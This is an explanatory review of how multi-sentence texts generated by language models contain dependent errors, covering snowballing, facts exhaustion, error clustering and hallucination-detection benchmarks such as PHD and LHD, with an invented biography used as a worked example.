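# Detecting hallucinations in multi-sentence generated text where sentences depend on one another

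## What counts as a hallucination and how sentences depend on one another

A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to continue any text it receives, one small piece at a time. A hallucination is a statement in generated text that is presented as fact but is false or unsupported by evidence. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Newer models still hallucinate. In the tests for *HalluWorld* (2026), which covered a dozen models, the strongest were close to perfect on what they had directly observed, but they still made mistakes on questions that required memory or working out what an action would cause.

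A checker can look up a single fact, such as a birthday. Biographies, encyclopedia entries and long answers are harder to check because one text can mix true and false statements, and the truth of one sentence can depend on the wording or truth of another.

### Agreement with the world and agreement with a source

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term "hallucination" to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the original sentence. Summarisation researchers then used it for any content that the source document did not support, even if it was true. As models came to answer questions without a source document, the term shifted towards its present meaning of content that conflicts with the facts.

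Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, distinguish factuality, which is agreement with the world, from faithfulness, which is agreement with what the user supplied, such as a document or an instruction. They also count a text's contradictions with itself as failures of faithfulness. An answer can be factual but unfaithful. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a user supplies the sentence that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and the model answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address.

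Some researchers do not count factual error as a kind of hallucination. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) reserve the word for output that conflicts with the model's training data or its input. Suppose a model whose training data ends in September 2023 names Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics. After the 2024 Paris games, that answer is factually wrong, but it is not a hallucination by their definition. The distinction is useful to developers because the two problems have different remedies. Declining to answer when unsure reduces a model's hallucinations but does not update its knowledge. The distinction matters less to someone checking a finished biography, who usually cannot inspect the training data. Bang and colleagues face the same problem, so they build their long-text test from Wikipedia, on the assumption that most advanced models trained on it. In practice,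 then, the two definitions often lead to much the same check. Both usages were still current in 2026. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, keeps the division of hallucination into factuality and faithfulness, while *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) treats hallucination and factuality as separate things.

Liu and colleagues give a definition that covers all of these. Let *y* be a text that a model writes in response to an input *x*, and let *C*(*y*) be the set of claims in it. Let *W* be a reference world, which is whatever counts as the truth for the purpose at hand (the facts, a document, a database), and let *P* be a policy for settling conflicts between sources. Each claim is then true, false or unknown. The text contains a hallucination with respect to *W* and *P* if and only if at least one claim in *C*(*y*)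 is false.

Under this definition, an unknown claim does not count against the text. Huang and colleagues are stricter and class unverifiable inventions as factuality hallucinations. One of their examples is an answer claiming that the building of the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger", an animal for which no evidence exists. The stricter definition seems better for a reader who will rely on the text, provided that the checker records "false" and "unsupported" separately, because a lack of evidence may only mean that the search was poor.

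### An invented biography and its nine claims

A passage is a generated text of several sentences that a checker judges as a whole. A claim is a short statement, extracted from a passage, that carries one piece of information and can be true or false. Sentences fall between the two and are an awkward unit because, as *FactSelfCheck* (Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) notes, one sentence can contain several facts and the same fact can appear in several sentences.

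The following biography is invented, and so are the person, the prize and the chemical:

> Mara Voss was born in Graz in 1931. She studied chemistry at the university there. In 1962 she won the Lenk Prize for her synthesis of corvanol. At 31 she was its youngest winner. She moved to Oslo in 1970.

Suppose that the truth is as follows. Voss's real birth year is 1928. She won the prize for work on dyes. The youngest winner was someone else, aged 33. Everything else in the passage holds. The passage then contains nine claims:

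| Sentence | Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mara Voss was born in Graz. | True |
| 1 | Mara Voss was born in 1931. | False (1928) |
| 2 | Mara Voss studied chemistry at the university in Graz. | True |
| 3 | Mara Voss won the Lenk Prize in 1962. | True |
| 3 | Mara Voss synthesised corvanol. | True |
| 3 | Mara Voss won the Lenk Prize for synthesising corvanol. | False (for work on dyes) |
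| 4 | Mara Voss was 31 when she won the Lenk Prize. | False (34, counting from 1928) |
| 4 | Mara Voss was the youngest winner of the Lenk Prize. | False (someone aged 33) |
| 5 | Mara Voss moved to Oslo in 1970. | True |

Five of the nine claims are true. The passage's factual precision, the share of its claims that the evidence supports, is therefore 5/9, or about 56%. Three of the five sentences contain an error. The passage as a whole counts as a hallucination because a single false claim is enough, however many claims it contains.

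### Kinds of dependence

The second sentence, "She studied chemistry at the university there," can't be checked by itself because "she" and "there" get their meaning from the sentence before. This is dependence by reference, and it affects truth as well as clarity. If the first sentence had wrongly put her birth in Vienna, the second would have become false with no change to its wording. The usual remedy is to rewrite each claim as a self-contained claim, one that a reader can understand and check without the rest of the passage. The claims in the table are written this way, with "there" replaced by "in Graz".

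A reference can also point to the wrong thing or to nothing clear, which *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) calls a coreference error. Its annotators judged summaries one sentence at a time but saw each sentence within the whole summary, because these errors can't be seen in a sentence on its own. *Discourse-Driven Evaluation* (2025) still uses the category. *Extractive is not Faithful* (Zhang, Wan and Bansal, 2022) shows most clearly that references can mislead even when no sentence is false. It studied systems that summarise a news article by copying whole or partial sentences from it. People labelled 1,600 such summaries and found at least one misleading feature in 30.3% of them. In 15.4% a reference had an unclear or missing target, and in 3.9% it pointed to the wrong one. The study measured faithfulness to the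 article and the systems are old, but its finding that moving a true sentence can be enough to mislead still applies.

The third sentence of the biography has a different fault. Voss did win the Lenk Prize in 1962, and she did synthesise corvanol, but she did not win the prize for that work. A false connection between true facts is a link error. Fang, Huang and colleagues (2024) give a real-world case involving Einstein's Nobel Prize and relativity in *Zero-resource Hallucination Detection for Text Generation via Graph-based Contextual Knowledge Triples Modeling*. Whether a checker catches such an error depends on how it splits the sentence. Many systems store facts as knowledge triples, each made of a subject, a relation and an object. If the third sentence becomes (Voss, received, Lenk Prize) and (Voss, synthesised, corvanol), both triples pass and the checker misses the error. The table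 shows the error only because the connection has its own row.

The order of sentences can also imply a causal link without a word such as "for" or "because". In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) used this to create misleading texts. They took 1,303 accurate summaries of books and television episodes, had a model break each one into a sequence of events, shuffled the events and had the model rewrite them as a smooth story. Each event was still accurate, but the implied causes were wrong. They then asked several checkers to tell the accurate versions from the shuffled ones, given the source text, and scored each checker on a scale where 50 is guesswork and 100 is a perfect ranking. FActScore, a widely used method that checks claims one at a time, scored 50.5. The best score, 64.2, came from GPT-4o mini, a small 2024 model, reading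 the whole text at once. Because the shuffled texts were made to deceive, the experiment doesn't measure how often models produce such texts unprompted. Stronger models may well do better when they read the whole text, but a stronger model will not improve a method that discards the order of events before checking.

The fourth sentence, about the age and the record, contains two derived errors, which are false claims that follow from an earlier false claim in the same passage. If Voss had been born in 1931, she would have been 31 in 1962 and younger than the real youngest winner, who was 33, so the whole sentence would be true. The inference is valid, unlike the connection between the prize and corvanol, but it starts from the wrong birth year. A checker that examines this sentence alone can find that both claims are false, but not that they and the wrong birth year are, in a sense, one mistake.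 The scoring rules determine how many mistakes to count.

If an editor corrects only the birth year, the woman in the passage is born in 1928 but is 31 in 1962. A checker can detect this contradiction between sentences without outside evidence, but can't tell from it which sentence is wrong. The original passage contains no contradiction because the false birth year and the false age agree. Consistency within a passage is therefore weak evidence of truth, and derived errors make it even weaker.

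When a model mixes up two people who share a name, it can write a passage in which every claim is true of one or the other. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, had models write biographies from Wikipedia passages for names that several people share. Llama-2-13b-chat wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970, but the birth date belongs to a swimmer and the death date to a man in American football. Wikipedia supports each claim in the biography, so its FActScore is 100%, yet the man it describes never existed. Chiang and Lee found the same error in four open models of the time, while ChatGPT handled shared names much better. The Voss biography would contain this error if the woman who moved to Oslo were a painter also called Mara Voss. Checking a self-contained claim with the full name in it would not reveal the error, since the name fits both women.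 Only the rest of the passage shows that the sentence about Oslo is meant to be about the chemist.

The dependence described so far comes from what the sentences mean. Sentences can also be statistically dependent because errors cluster, so a passage with one false sentence is more likely to contain others. The wrong birth year and the wrong reason for the prize are logically unrelated, and correcting one doesn't change the other. But both errors may have occurred because the training data contained very little about Mara Voss. Huang and colleagues review evidence that models answer less accurately about subjects that few training documents cover. Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on the error rate for facts with no pattern to learn, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, a model with no further training should get at least 20% of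 birthdays wrong. A model that has to guess one detail about an obscure person will probably have to guess several.

*Enhancing Hallucination Detection via Future Context* (2025) reports this clustering in biographies by GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, where false sentences follow a false sentence more often than they follow a true one. Limited knowledge of the subject could produce this correlation, and so could a first error that leads to the next. Either way, an error in one sentence is a reason to check its neighbours more closely. The cause matters more for correction, because repairing the first error helps with the rest only if it led to them.

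### Why an error can carry forward

A language model writes from left to right. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the prompt and everything written so far, then picks one and adds it to the text. Once "1931" appears in the first sentence, it is part of the input for every later step, and "31" becomes a likely number in a sentence about 1962. The model can add a correction later, but it does not go back and change the date. Training makes the problem worse, as *From Architecture to Output* (Sadi, Tasin and Naeem, 2026) explains, because the model learns to continue reference text but in use continues its own output, mistakes included. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. Error propagation is the general effect in which an earlier error in a text causes later ones, and *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation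 Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) confirms it in controlled tests. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) named a narrower case, snowballing, in which the model makes further false claims that support an earlier error, some of which it can identify as false when asked about them separately.

Kalai and colleagues argue that errors arise because a model has to fit the patterns of language from limited data, and that writing one word at a time is no more significant in a model than in a human speaker. This explanation of where errors start is compatible with the account of how they spread. When Sadi and colleagues replaced the first wrong fact in an answer with the right one, fewer later errors followed, but replacing it with a different wrong fact reduced later errors about as much.

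### What a detector takes in and gives out

Every detector takes the passage as input, and usually the prompt that produced it. Some also use documents or a search engine. Others, which papers call "zero-resource", use only the model's own further answers, probabilities or internal states. FactSelfCheck, the method of Sawczyn and colleagues, is a zero-resource detector that relies on resampling: the model answers the same prompt several more times, and the detector looks for claims that recur. It extracts knowledge triples from the passage, compares each one with the extra answers, and gives each a score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means a likelier hallucination. It then combines the triple scores within each sentence into a sentence score. Other detectors score only sentences, or only the passage. A threshold turns any of these scores into a verdict. For the Voss biography, an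 ideal detector would give high scores to the four false claims and low scores to the other five, and a more ambitious one would also show that the age and the record depend on the birth year.

The choice of unit also changes how easy the task looks. The base rate of a test set is the share of its claims, sentences or passages that are labeled "hallucinated". If the Voss biography were the entire test set, the base rate would be 4/9 for claims, 3/5 for sentences and 1 for passages. An always-flag baseline, a detector that labels every unit as hallucinated whatever it contains, would have an accuracy equal to the base rate in each case.

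## How far one error leads to another

Modelling the links between sentences helps a detector more when the errors in a passage cause one another than when they only share a cause. If early errors usually cause later ones, a detector should trace each error forward and give the most scrutiny to the sentences that depend on it. If errors occur together because the model has little information about the subject, a single estimate of how much it has gives most of the benefit, and the order of the sentences matters much less. The evidence favours a common cause in biographies and propagation in arguments and calculations, but this conclusion rests on comparing quite different experiments.

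### Snowballing in yes-or-no questions

The clearest early example of one error causing another comes from Zhang and colleagues, who tested two 2023 models, ChatGPT and GPT-4, on three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. The first set asked whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 was prime, and the correct answer was always yes. The second asked whether any US senator had both represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and the correct answer was always no. The third listed 12 one-way flights among 14 cities and asked whether a traveller could get from one city to another, which was never possible.

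Most of these questions take several steps to work out, but in over 95% of cases the models began with "Yes" or "No" and explained afterwards. ChatGPT got 60% of the questions wrong and GPT-4 got 83% wrong. To justify a wrong answer, a model then had to make a false claim. For example, after wrongly saying that 9,677 is not prime, GPT-4 claimed that it equals 13 × 745.

The researchers asked the same model about each supporting claim in a separate session, for instance whether 9,677 is divisible by 13. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own supporting claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%. In those cases the model could recognise the claim as false, so the answer it had already given is a likelier cause of the error than missing knowledge. ChatGPT's rate ranged from 37% on prime numbers to 97% on flights. The test may also overstate how well a model recognises its errors if the model tends to answer "no",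 since that was always the correct answer to the divisibility questions.

Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt cut the error rates to 9% for ChatGPT and 4% for GPT-4. Reasoning models now work step by step without being prompted, so this form of snowballing is probably less common than it was in 2023. But reasoning before answering mainly makes an early error less likely. GPT-4 still gave 58 wrong answers with this prompt, and 55 of them contained a false claim that it rejected when asked about it separately.

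### Length and errors in biographies

In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that longer biographies by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had lower factual precision. They asked the model for biographies of 183 people at five lengths from 100 to 500 words, and scored the results with BAFE, their own checker, which uses Wikipedia and web searches. Precision was about 94.5% at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. Descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as a virus, showed a smaller decline, from 98.1% to 96.9%.

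Zhao and colleagues considered three explanations. Earlier errors might cause later ones, a longer text might be harder for the model to keep track of, or the model might run out of facts it can state reliably.

To look for error propagation, they marked each claim in a biography 0 if the evidence supported it and 1 if not, and kept the marks in order. They then computed the autocorrelation, which measures how closely a series matches a copy of itself shifted by *k* places:

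*r*ₖ = Σ (*x*ₜ − *x̄*)(*x*ₜ₊ₖ − *x̄*) / Σ (*x*ₜ − *x̄*)²

Here *x*ₜ is the mark for claim *t*, *x̄* is the average mark in that biography, *N* is the number of claims, and *k* is the lag. The upper sum runs from *t* = 1 to *N* − *k*, and the lower sum runs over all *N* claims. A value near 0 means an error does little to predict whether the claim *k* places later is also wrong. GPT-4o averaged about 0.1 at lag one and close to zero at every longer lag. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, reached 0.18 at lag one and also fell to about zero at longer lags.

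The measure can miss real propagation, as the Voss biography shows. Its nine claims give the series 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0. Both *r*₁ and *r*₅ are about 0.01, even though the false birth year in second place leads directly to the false age in seventh place. An error's consequences can appear at any distance, so an average at one fixed distance dilutes them. Subtracting each biography's average also removes any tendency for errors to be more common in biographies of obscure people. The low values therefore show that errors seldom come in runs within a biography, but not that they are spread evenly across biographies.

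A more direct test was to falsify the first sentence and let GPT-4o write the rest. In one example, the researchers moved Harrison Ford's birth date from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943. Precision in the two versions was as follows:

| Part of the biography | Original first sentence | Falsified first sentence |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 97.08% | 82.95% |
| Second sentence | 92.01% | 91.50% |
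| All sentences after the first | 90.79% | 91.17% |

About 60 claims followed the first sentence, so one extra false claim per biography would have lowered precision by roughly 1.7 points, but precision rose slightly. The falsified versions also contained about two fewer claims on average, and GPT-4o may have left out some details it would otherwise have got wrong.

This is good evidence against a large cascade in biographies, but the test was mild. Most of the claims in the falsified sentences were still true, and a birth date that is off by a year affects little besides the person's age. Opening a biography with the wrong profession might lead to more errors.

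Zhao and colleagues tested whether length itself lowers precision. They had GPT-4o write a section on a person's early life or personal life, followed by 200 words on the person's career. They varied the length of the opening section and scored only the career section. As the section on early life grew from 100 to about 400 words, precision in the career section fell only from 92.50% to 92.26%. When the opening section covered personal life, precision in the career section rose slightly.

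The results better supported the remaining explanation, which the researchers call facts exhaustion, meaning that the model runs out of well-known facts about a topic. They compared 400 words on a single topic with 400 words divided between two topics, and pooled the results so that each topic had equal weight. Dividing the text raised precision by 2.25 to 2.86 percentage points. For early life and personal life, precision rose from 82.49% to 85.35%. GPT-4o therefore made more mistakes when it had to write more about one topic, even at the same total length. The researchers could not inspect the model's knowledge directly, but facts exhaustion fits all of their results better than propagation does.

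### Replacing the first wrong fact

Sadi and colleagues also changed the first important fact in a text, but they worked with answers in which the model had already built on an error. They put 200 obscure factual questions to three models and kept 111 answers that stated a wrong fact and then elaborated on it. For example, when asked who developed Japan's first arc lamp, the open model GPT-OSS-120B named the wrong engineer, then added an employer and a city for the demonstration. The researchers replaced the name with the right one, Ichisuke Fujioka, or with a different wrong one, and let the model continue from there.

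With the right fact in place, the share of answers containing a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. This drop alone is not strong evidence of propagation. The original answers were selected because they had elaborated on an error, so their rate was bound to be high, and almost any fresh continuation would probably have lowered it.

Comparing the two replacements avoids this problem because the model wrote a new continuation after each. The right fact had no detectable advantage. After it, 54.6% of answers had no later errors, compared with 60.8% after the different wrong fact, a gap that chance alone could easily produce (p = 0.38). With only 97 answers, the comparison could have missed a modest benefit from the right fact.

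When the researchers asked the questions again in isolation, the models answered only 2 of the 111 correctly. In the snowballing experiments, by contrast, the models could reject most of their own false claims. A model that doesn't know who developed the lamp probably knows little about Fujioka either, so it has little to add even when given the right name. Sadi and colleagues leave open two explanations: any replacement may break a chain of elaboration that suited the original name, or the later claims may have been invented separately and the new wording happened to make them less likely. In either case, an editor who corrects the first error in a passage about an obscure subject has no good reason to trust the rest.

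### Errors with a common cause

A run of errors can look like propagation even when no error caused another. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025), sixteen open models answered prompts that each combined five factual questions on one topic. Accuracy fell from 51.3% on the first question to 30.1% on the fifth. It also depended on the preceding answers, dropping from 45% to 24% after three wrong answers in a row. The researchers interpreted these results as confirmation of snowballing.

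However, they took half of their 600 topics from Wikipedia's most viewed pages and half from its least viewed, so a run of wrong answers may be a sign that the topic is obscure. Suppose that a model gets 60% of questions right on popular topics and 20% on obscure ones, and that its answers within a topic don't affect one another. Its overall accuracy is 40%. After three wrong answers, the odds are 8 to 1 that the topic is obscure, and the expected accuracy on the next question is 24%. These invented figures reproduce the observed low point without any error causing another.

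In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) found that among Qwen3 models, a family of open models, an unsupported claim was 1.08 to 1.71 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one. The ratio rose with model size, from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). To partly control for the difficulty of the topic, Chakrabarti also looked only at answers that mix supported and unsupported claims, and the ratio stayed above 1. These mixed answers still cover both harder and easier subjects, so difficulty, as a common cause of the errors, could still account for some of the effect.

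The rise in the ratio with model size may also partly reflect a ceiling on the smallest model's ratio. In that model, 74% of the claims that followed a supported claim were unsupported. Since no rate can exceed 100%, its ratio could not have gone above about 1.35. The corresponding rate in the 8-billion-parameter model was 29%, which left far more room for an increase. The larger model made fewer errors overall, though its errors were more tightly clustered.

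Chakrabarti also tried intervening after the first unsupported claim. The procedure compared the word probabilities of the model writing the text with those of a stronger model, and made words less likely where the disagreement was unusual. The share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74%, so the later errors were not inevitable. But the first error stayed in the text, so the experiment doesn't measure how many later errors it caused. Changing the error itself, as Zhao and colleagues and Sadi and colleagues did, is a better test of that.

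Whatever causes errors to cluster, finding one is as much a reason to doubt the claims before it as those after it. Tracing dependencies provides further information only when particular claims depend on the false one.

### Errors near the end of long texts

A fall in accuracy towards the end of a text might suggest that errors have been building up. Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, found such a fall in summaries of long documents, though they measured faithfulness to the source rather than factuality. They divided each summary into five equal parts and scored the claims in each part from 0 to 1. When Llama-3.1-8B summarised Wikipedia text of about 8,000 tokens, the scores from first part to last were 0.76, 0.70, 0.72, 0.69 and 0.61. Scores for human-written summaries of news articles dipped in the middle and recovered at the end,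 so the late fall is not inherent to summaries.

Mistral-7B, another open model, mostly did not show this pattern. With documents of about 3,000 tokens, its scores rose from 0.73 in the first part of the summary to 0.83 in the last. Mistral also continues from its own mistakes, so if propagation were the main cause of the late fall, its scores should have fallen late too.

Yang and colleagues point instead to attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the earlier text when it chooses the next word. As Llama's summaries grew, it gave more weight to its own sentences and less to the source, while Mistral's weights stayed more even. This is a correlation in a handful of models, but it fits the result of one remedy they tried. When Llama summarised the document in pieces and then merged the results, the last part scored 0.75, close to the average of 0.77 for the other four.

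This is compatible with the finding that earlier text did not harm GPT-4o's career sections. Late errors can come from running out of familiar facts when a model writes a biography from memory, and from drifting away from the source when it works from a document. Neither cause requires an earlier error. A checker with limited time can reasonably start with the end of a long text, provided that the model tends to make more errors there.

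### Separate facts and dependent steps

The kind of text explains much of the disagreement between these experiments. Most claims in a biography don't follow from one another, and Zhao and colleagues mostly changed facts on which little else depended. In Zhang and colleagues' questions, the whole explanation had to support the first word. A proof, a calculation or a chain of legal reasoning is closer to these questions, because nearly every step uses an earlier one. The number of later claims that depend on an error is therefore a better guide to its likely damage than its position in the text.

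One error can also lead to another when the parts of an answer don't logically depend on each other. Amit and colleagues gave models a string of DNA letters and asked for the partner of each one (A pairs with T, and C with G). Each letter of the answer depends only on the input, so a mistake in one has no logical bearing on the next. The researchers falsified some of the correct letters in a model's partial answer, or corrected some of the wrong ones, and had the model produce the next letter again. Falsifying letters made the next letter more likely to be wrong, and this effect was larger than the improvement from correcting letters. The share of correct letters in the whole answer so far mattered about twice as much as the share in the last ten. Errors also became more likely as the answer grew longer, but almost all of that increase appeared within the first 67 letters.

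One possible reason is that a partial answer full of mistakes serves as an example that the model follows. The amount of error may also matter. This experiment varied the share of mistakes across the whole answer, whereas the biography experiment falsified one sentence and left most of the claims true. It is not yet known how GPT-4o would continue a biography in which a third of the claims were already false.

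*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) examined six research agents, which plan searches, read the results and write a report. The 100 test queries were selected because they tended to produce hallucinations. Between 22% and 32% of the agents' claims either lacked support in the material they had retrieved or cited the wrong document. But in the five agents whose plans were visible, only 0.2% to 1.8% of planned steps built on an earlier hallucination. New search results may stop many errors before they spread.

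In the Gemini and OpenAI agents, more than 57% of the errors that started a chain came in the first third of the work. Some imbalance is to be expected, since an early error has more steps left to affect. Zhan and colleagues also inferred many of the links between errors from whether one claim logically supports another, so a restatement of an error can count as its consequence.

Errors last longer when no new evidence comes in. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) follows false figures through a chain of four stages, in which one model's output becomes the next model's input. As a bare number became part of a narrative and finally an approved conclusion, GPT-4o's rate of detecting the error fell by 21.1 percentage points. Running the same checks between stages instead of at the end reduced the share of errors that survived by 42.2 points.

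Within a single text, Chakrabarti found that semantic entropy, which is how much the meaning varies when a model answers the same question repeatedly, was 28% to 34% lower for errors that directly followed another error than for the first error in a run. A detector that relies on this variation is therefore more likely to miss the follow-on errors than the first one. This is a practical reason to check early claims first and to use the verdicts when judging the claims that depend on them.

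## Test sets of generated biographies and other long texts

To test whether a detector handles dependent sentences, a developer needs passages in which people have already marked the errors. People may label each claim, each sentence or only the whole passage, and that choice limits what the set can test. If the Voss biography had a single label for the whole passage, a detector that found the wrong reason for the prize but missed the wrong birth year would get full credit. Sentence labels would reveal the missed error, but they wouldn't show that the wrong age follows from the wrong year. None of the main test sets records that kind of link.

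The age of the text also matters, and most labelled sets contain text from models that are now several years old. Checking a long text by hand is slow, and recent models make so few errors on familiar subjects that a labeller has to read a lot of text to find any.

### Short articles by GPT-3 and ChatGPT

Manakul and colleagues made WikiBio-GPT3 in 2023 to test SelfCheckGPT, a detector that relies on resampling. It contains 238 biographies written by GPT-3, with every sentence labeled for accuracy. The reference was WikiBio, an older collection of Wikipedia biographies. Only 12 of the 238 passages are entirely true, so 95% contain at least one error.

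The labels keep the sentences in order, so the set is useful for studying how false sentences cluster, which researchers have found in runs in GPT-3's biographies. It is a poor test of how well detectors classify whole passages, because 12 passages with no false sentences are too few to measure precisely how often a detector flags a true passage as false.

In *A New Benchmark and Reverse Validation Method for Passage-level Hallucination Detection*, Yang, Sun and Wan (2023) built a better-balanced set called PHD. They wanted errors that ChatGPT made naturally rather than on request, so they looked for subjects it probably knew little about. Because they could not inspect its training data, they used the number of Google results for each subject as a stand-in. They drew 100 subjects from each of three bands of result counts and asked ChatGPT for a brief Wikipedia article on each.

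ChatGPT's articles contained an error for 14 of the 100 subjects with more than a million results, 24 of the 100 with 100,000 to a million, and 40 of the 100 with fewer. Overall, 78 of the 300 articles are hallucinated, a base rate of 26%. That rate reflects the equal number of subjects in each group and doesn't estimate how often ChatGPT went wrong in ordinary use.

Three labellers, chosen from ten by a qualification test, first compared each article with the Wikipedia entry on its subject and set aside those they could not settle. They then looked for the missing evidence on official sites from the first page of Google results. They also marked the words they thought wrong or unsupported. To monitor quality, Yang and colleagues mixed in articles they had labelled themselves. Agreement on these averaged 0.848 on Cohen's kappa, a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is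 perfect. Fleiss' kappa, a related measure for more than two labellers, was 0.77.

In PHD, an article counts as non-factual if it contains even one minor error or one claim that no evidence supports. Evidence is hard to find for subjects with few Google results, so some of the rise from 14 to 40 between bands may come from true claims that the labellers could not confirm.

PHD is useful for testing detectors that give a quick verdict on a short article, and for seeing how those verdicts vary with the obscurity of the subject. Its main labels can't be used to test whether a detector traces one error to another.

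### Claims, prompts and marked answers

Min and colleagues (2023) built FActScore's test set by having people label the claims in biographies generated by three systems of the time. Wikipedia supported 58% of ChatGPT's claims. Developers can use the labels to compare an automatic checker with human verdicts claim by claim. The labels don't help with errors that arise from combining claims, such as treating two men called Dick Hanley as one.

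AI companies that report a FActScore result today use only the benchmark's questions. xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025), for example, uses a set of 500 requests for biographies. The model being tested writes new texts and another model grades them, so the human labels from 2023 don't apply.

Wei and colleagues released LongFact in 2024. It contains 2,280 prompts on 38 topics, according to *LongFact Objects*, an entry in LLM Stats' benchmark directory. A language model wrote the prompts. Some ask for a detailed answer about a specific object, such as a person or place, and others about a broad concept. LongFact doesn't include answers, so anyone who wants to test a detector on it must first generate them and have people label them.

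HaluQuestQA (Sachdeva and colleagues, 2025) uses questions that need long answers instead of encyclopedia topics. It pairs human answers with model answers, and experts marked the faulty spans in both. The marks also cover faults such as irrelevance and incompleteness, so anyone studying factuality has to select the factual errors first. The marks show where an error is but not what it depends on.

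### Articles written to contain linked facts

In all of these sets, any dependence between sentences is accidental. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) set out to create such dependence in *Hallucination Detection in Long-Form Text Generated by LLMs*. Their set, LHD, contains 300 encyclopedia-style articles generated by DeepSeek-V3.2, an open Chinese model. The subjects range from literature and science to sport, and fall into three frequency bands with the same limits as PHD's.

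The prompt requires more than 512 tokens of prose without lists or headings. Each article must include events with several participants, places and times, state causes and sequences, and build chains of facts that extend across the text. The prompt includes two sample articles, on the Apollo programme and the Louvre. It also requires accuracy, so the errors in LHD occur naturally, but the dense links between facts are a product of the instructions. The model wrote five further articles for each subject, which makes the set convenient for testing detectors that rely on resampling.

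Three people, again chosen from ten, labelled the sentences in the same two stages as PHD. An article counted as hallucinated if any of its sentences did. Their instructions were to read each sentence in context, especially where it mentioned a person or a time, and to count distorted relationships as errors. This should cover both dependence by reference and link errors. Fleiss' kappa was 0.75, close to PHD's 0.77 despite the much longer texts.

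Under the guidelines, an unverifiable sentence is not a hallucination, but the second stage ended with only two labels, factual and non-factual. Li and colleagues don't explain which label the remaining unverifiable sentences received.

The paper gives the base rate of false sentences as 91%, with 85% in the most familiar band, 89% in the middle and 98% in the least familiar, but these figures probably refer to whole articles. If they were rates for sentences, DeepSeek-V3.2 would have written about ten false sentences for every true one. That is hard to believe of a recent model when over 90% of the claims in GPT-4o's biographies were correct.

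A rough calculation supports this reading. LHD articles are 5.8 times as long as PHD's. Suppose that every stretch of text as long as a PHD article had PHD's chance of containing an error, and that the stretches were independent. For a band with chance *p*, the share of long articles with at least one error would be

1 − (1 − *p*)^5.8

With PHD's rates of 14%, 24% and 40%, this gives 58%, 80% and 95%. Clustering of errors would lower these figures, as might the use of DeepSeek-V3.2, a newer model than the ChatGPT of 2023, while the demand for dense detail would raise them. Still, length alone can raise a set's base rate from PHD's level most of the way to LHD's. A baseline that flags every article would be right on about 91% of LHD's articles.

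### How much linking the LHD prompt adds

To separate length from structure, Li and colleagues made two variants of PHD. For Long-PHD, GPT-3.5 wrote at least 512 tokens on PHD's subjects with no instruction about structure. For Structure-PHD, the prompt encouraged sections and a hierarchy but did not specify a length.

They compared the sets in two ways. The first was the Long Dependency Score, which Chen and colleagues devised in 2024 to pick out training documents whose distant parts depend on each other. It measures how much better a model predicts a later segment of a text after seeing an earlier one. It gives more weight to segments that are far apart and discounts mere repetition.

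For the second measure, Li and colleagues turned each article into a graph in which every fact is a node connected to the people, places and other things it mentions. They then averaged the shortest distances, counted in facts, from each false fact to the facts that bear on it. A distance of 0 means that the error stands alone, 1 or 2 is a short dependency, and 3 or more is a long one.

| Set | Average tokens | Long Dependency Score | Errors with long dependency | Short | None |
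|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHD | 111 | 0.96 | 17% | 64% | 19% |
| WikiBio-GPT3 | 229 | 2.89 | 19% | 55% | 26% |
| Long-PHD | 587 | 7.51 | 24% | 57% | 19% |
| Structure-PHD | 226 | 10.42 | 32% | 32% | 36% |
| LHD | 644 | 29.39 | 60% | 28% | 12% |

LHD has far more long-range dependence than the other sets by both measures. Length alone doesn't explain this, since Long-PHD is nearly as long and scores about a quarter as much. Per 100 tokens, however, LHD and Structure-PHD both score 4.6, while the other three sets score between 0.9 and 1.3. LHD's total is higher than Structure-PHD's because LHD is nearly three times as long.

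The variants are not clean controls either. GPT-3.5 wrote Long-PHD and DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote LHD, so the gap between them reflects both the prompt and the newer model. Structure-PHD encourages explicit sections, which the LHD prompt forbids. A better control would have DeepSeek-V3.2 write an article of the same length on each LHD subject, using an ordinary prompt.

A more serious problem is that distance in the graph differs from distance in the text. In the Voss biography, the false birth year and the false age are both facts about Mara Voss, so they are neighbours in the graph. Even if forty sentences separated them, the dependency would still count as short. A long dependency needs a chain of different things, such as one from Voss to her prize, then to the prize's founder, then to the founder's teacher. The LHD prompt specifies such chains. Most biographies keep returning to one person,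 so an error can look local in the graph even when it affects sentences much later in the text.

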